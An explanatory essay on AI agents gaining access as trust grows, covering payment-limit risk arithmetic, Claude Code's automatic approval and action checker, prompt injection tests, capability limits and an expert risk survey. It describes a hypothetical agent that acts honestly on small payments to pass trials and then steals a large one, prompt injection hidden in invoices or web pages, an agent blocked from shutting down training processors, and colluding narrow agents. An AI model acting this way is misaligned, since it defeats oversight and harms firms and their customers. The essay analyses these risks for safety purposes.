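Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to make payments. In the illustrative figures below, the expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the amount the error would cost. This is a maximum, because it assumes that every payment is at the limit and that an error loses the whole payment.

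| Agent | Error rate | Payment limit | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | up to $10,000 |
| Better agent, same limit | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | up to $1,000 |
| Better agent, higher limit | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | up to $10,000 |
| Better agent, highest limit | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | up to $100,000 |

The better agent makes a tenth as many errors. Its owner sees this, trusts it more and raises its limit from $10 million to $1 billion. The expected loss is ten times what it was with the worse agent, because access grew a hundredfold while the error rate fell only tenfold.

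A limit of $100 million would keep the expected loss at its original level, but errors would be rarer and ten times as large. A firm that could survive several $10 million losses might not survive one of $100 million.

The agent may still be safer than whoever made the billion-dollar payments before. If a person made them, with an error once in 2,000 payments, the expected loss was up to $500,000 per payment, so the agent would reduce it by 80%. The total risk rises if the agent replaces something more reliable, such as two people checking each other's work, or if the firm starts making huge payments that it wouldn't have made without the agent.

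### How programmers came to trust Claude

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how quickly people give a useful agent more freedom. Claude Code lets Claude write software and run commands on a user's computer. Users approved 97% of Claude's requests for permission. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules letting Claude run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

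In August, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. A separate program now checks each action and blocks any that look destructive or risky.

Approving 97% of requests could be reasonable if nearly all of them were harmless. To find out how carefully people check, Anthropic paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

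The automatic check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the human testers missed 86%. At those rates, Claude would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under the automatic check for more of them to get through than under human review. Anthropic says business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. The total risk may therefore have fallen here, even though Claude gained more freedom.

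The evidence has some weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The tasks could become more dangerous as well as more numerous. Inside Anthropic, the automatic check once blocked a Claude agent from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training other models. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

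### An agent that waits for the right moment

The payment calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on large and small payments. That is fair for some accidents, but not for an agent that chooses when to do harm.

Suppose an agent makes 9,999 payments of $1,000 and one of $1 billion. If it has a random 1-in-10,000 chance of losing each payment, the expected loss is about $101,000. An agent that handles every small payment honestly and steals the large one has the same error rate, but the loss is $1 billion.

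Testing the agent on small payments wouldn't reveal the difference. Imagine 100 agents, of which 49 are completely reliable, 50 are careless and one is waiting for a large payment to steal. In a trial with small payments, the 49 reliable agents and the one that is waiting all pass, along with five careless agents that get lucky. The trial removed only careless agents, so the share waiting to steal rises from 1% to 1.8%. The owner then raises the payment limit for all 55, which lets the dishonest agent steal a large payment.

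No AI is known to have done this with real payments, but METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models is based mainly on the models' limited abilities.

An honest agent can also become dangerous if someone else takes control of it. In a prompt injection attack, a criminal hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page, and can wait to do so until the agent has a high payment limit. Trajectory Labs tested such attacks for Anthropic. It made 720 attempts against three Claude models with automatic checking turned on, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode, 5.83% succeeded. But the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model. A criminal hoping to steal $1 billion could tune them to the current one and try many more times.

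The firm can protect itself from both kinds of theft by capping the agent's daily payments and keeping the cap however good the agent's record is. The cap also limits how much the firm benefits from a better agent, so the firm will be tempted to raise it.

### More use, more money, better models

A similar process can happen across a whole company. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* explains that better models attract more users, who bring in revenue that helps pay for the next models and feedback that helps improve them. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* calls this kind of cycle a "flywheel". As people use AI for more things, they give it access to more files and accounts and let it make more decisions, so its access grows along with its ability.

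How far the loop goes depends on how much each round brings in compared with the last. Suppose a better model brings in $1 billion, which pays for improvements that bring in another $500 million, then $250 million, and so on. The total will never pass $2 billion. But if each round brings in 10% more than the last, the total reaches about $18.5 billion after ten more rounds and keeps growing.

Sienicki and Sienicki list several things that could slow AI development, including shortages of computing power, energy or data, the time experiments take, and diminishing returns. Customers could also decide that AI isn't worth the money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reports that more than half of chief executives saw little benefit from using AI in their workforce. It also describes concerns that AI companies are investing in each other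 while relatively little money comes from outside. Such investment could keep the loop going for a while even if customers got little out of AI.

The loop can also fund better safety measures, such as the program that checks Claude's actions. But safety work can take longer than product development. If a company releases a new model every three months and a full safety review takes six, each review will finish after a newer model is in use. Strict limits that apply to every model would help reduce the risk from models whose reviews are unfinished.

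### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

One way to interrupt this process is to build systems that lack something they would need to escape human control. Anthony Aguirre distinguishes three properties of AI systems: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). More than 100 contributors from 13 countries adopted this division in 2026, when they agreed in Singapore on priorities for AI safety research. They consider systems high in all three the hardest to control.

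AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent in one field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car might drive better than any person, but the risk of people losing control of it would be negligible because its abilities would be so narrow.

The Singapore group suggests ways to limit each property. To reduce autonomy, developers can confine an agent to an environment where it can't affect much. To reduce generality, they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Unlearning isn't very durable, because even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining aimed at restoring the knowledge. Leaving dangerous material out of the training text seems to work better. To limit intelligence, people can use a weaker model for simple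 jobs, such as summarising a document.

These limits follow the product model, in which a low level of one property is supposed to make the whole system much safer. That is plausible for loss of control, but less so for other harms. A self-driving car can kill people without escaping anyone's control, and a narrow biology tool could help someone make a pathogen. Several narrow systems might also make up for each other's limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that people might be able to run narrow agents safely, but warns that the agents could collude. It proposes having a separate AI, with no goals of its own, predict whether an agent's next action could cause harm.

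The three properties also leave out values and much of what access covers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses autonomy, generality, goal complexity and "efficacy", which is roughly a system's power to affect its surroundings. Efficacy helps distinguish a chatbot from the same model with control of a bank account. But a complex goal can be good or bad, so this longer list still doesn't show whether a system is trustworthy.

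Companies also have reasons to reject these limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that developers could in theory build a highly capable AI that doesn't act on its own, but says economic pressure to reduce human oversight is a major force against doing so.

### What 272 experts expect

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate these risks, so researchers have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, participants could see the group's earlier answers and reasons, and change their own. Participants rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

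For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe for four of the risks they considered most severe.

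| Risk | No new measures | 95% confidence interval | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous abilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The first two risks overlap. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count as either, so their percentages shouldn't be added. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures.

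Those figures are less extreme than they seem, because the survey defines catastrophe broadly. Its definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy and human rights. A $100 billion loss would be very serious, but much less bad than ten million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

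Saeri and colleagues also point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher chances than superforecasters do. People who were already worried may have been more likely to take part, and 79% of participants were from Europe or North America. The experts also had to imagine what "practical measures" would involve. The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, but it is also uncertain because the four confidence intervals overlap.

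The experts surveyed expected practical measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, and two of the four risks in the table depend largely on who controls AI and how they behave. This fits the view that catastrophe depends on much more than an AI's abilities, though the survey can't show which model of risk is right.

The experts also thought that users and the public were the most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them. Similarly, if the payments firm handles other people's money, it gains from letting its agent make larger payments, while its customers could bear much of any loss. The firm then has less reason to keep the limit at $10 million.
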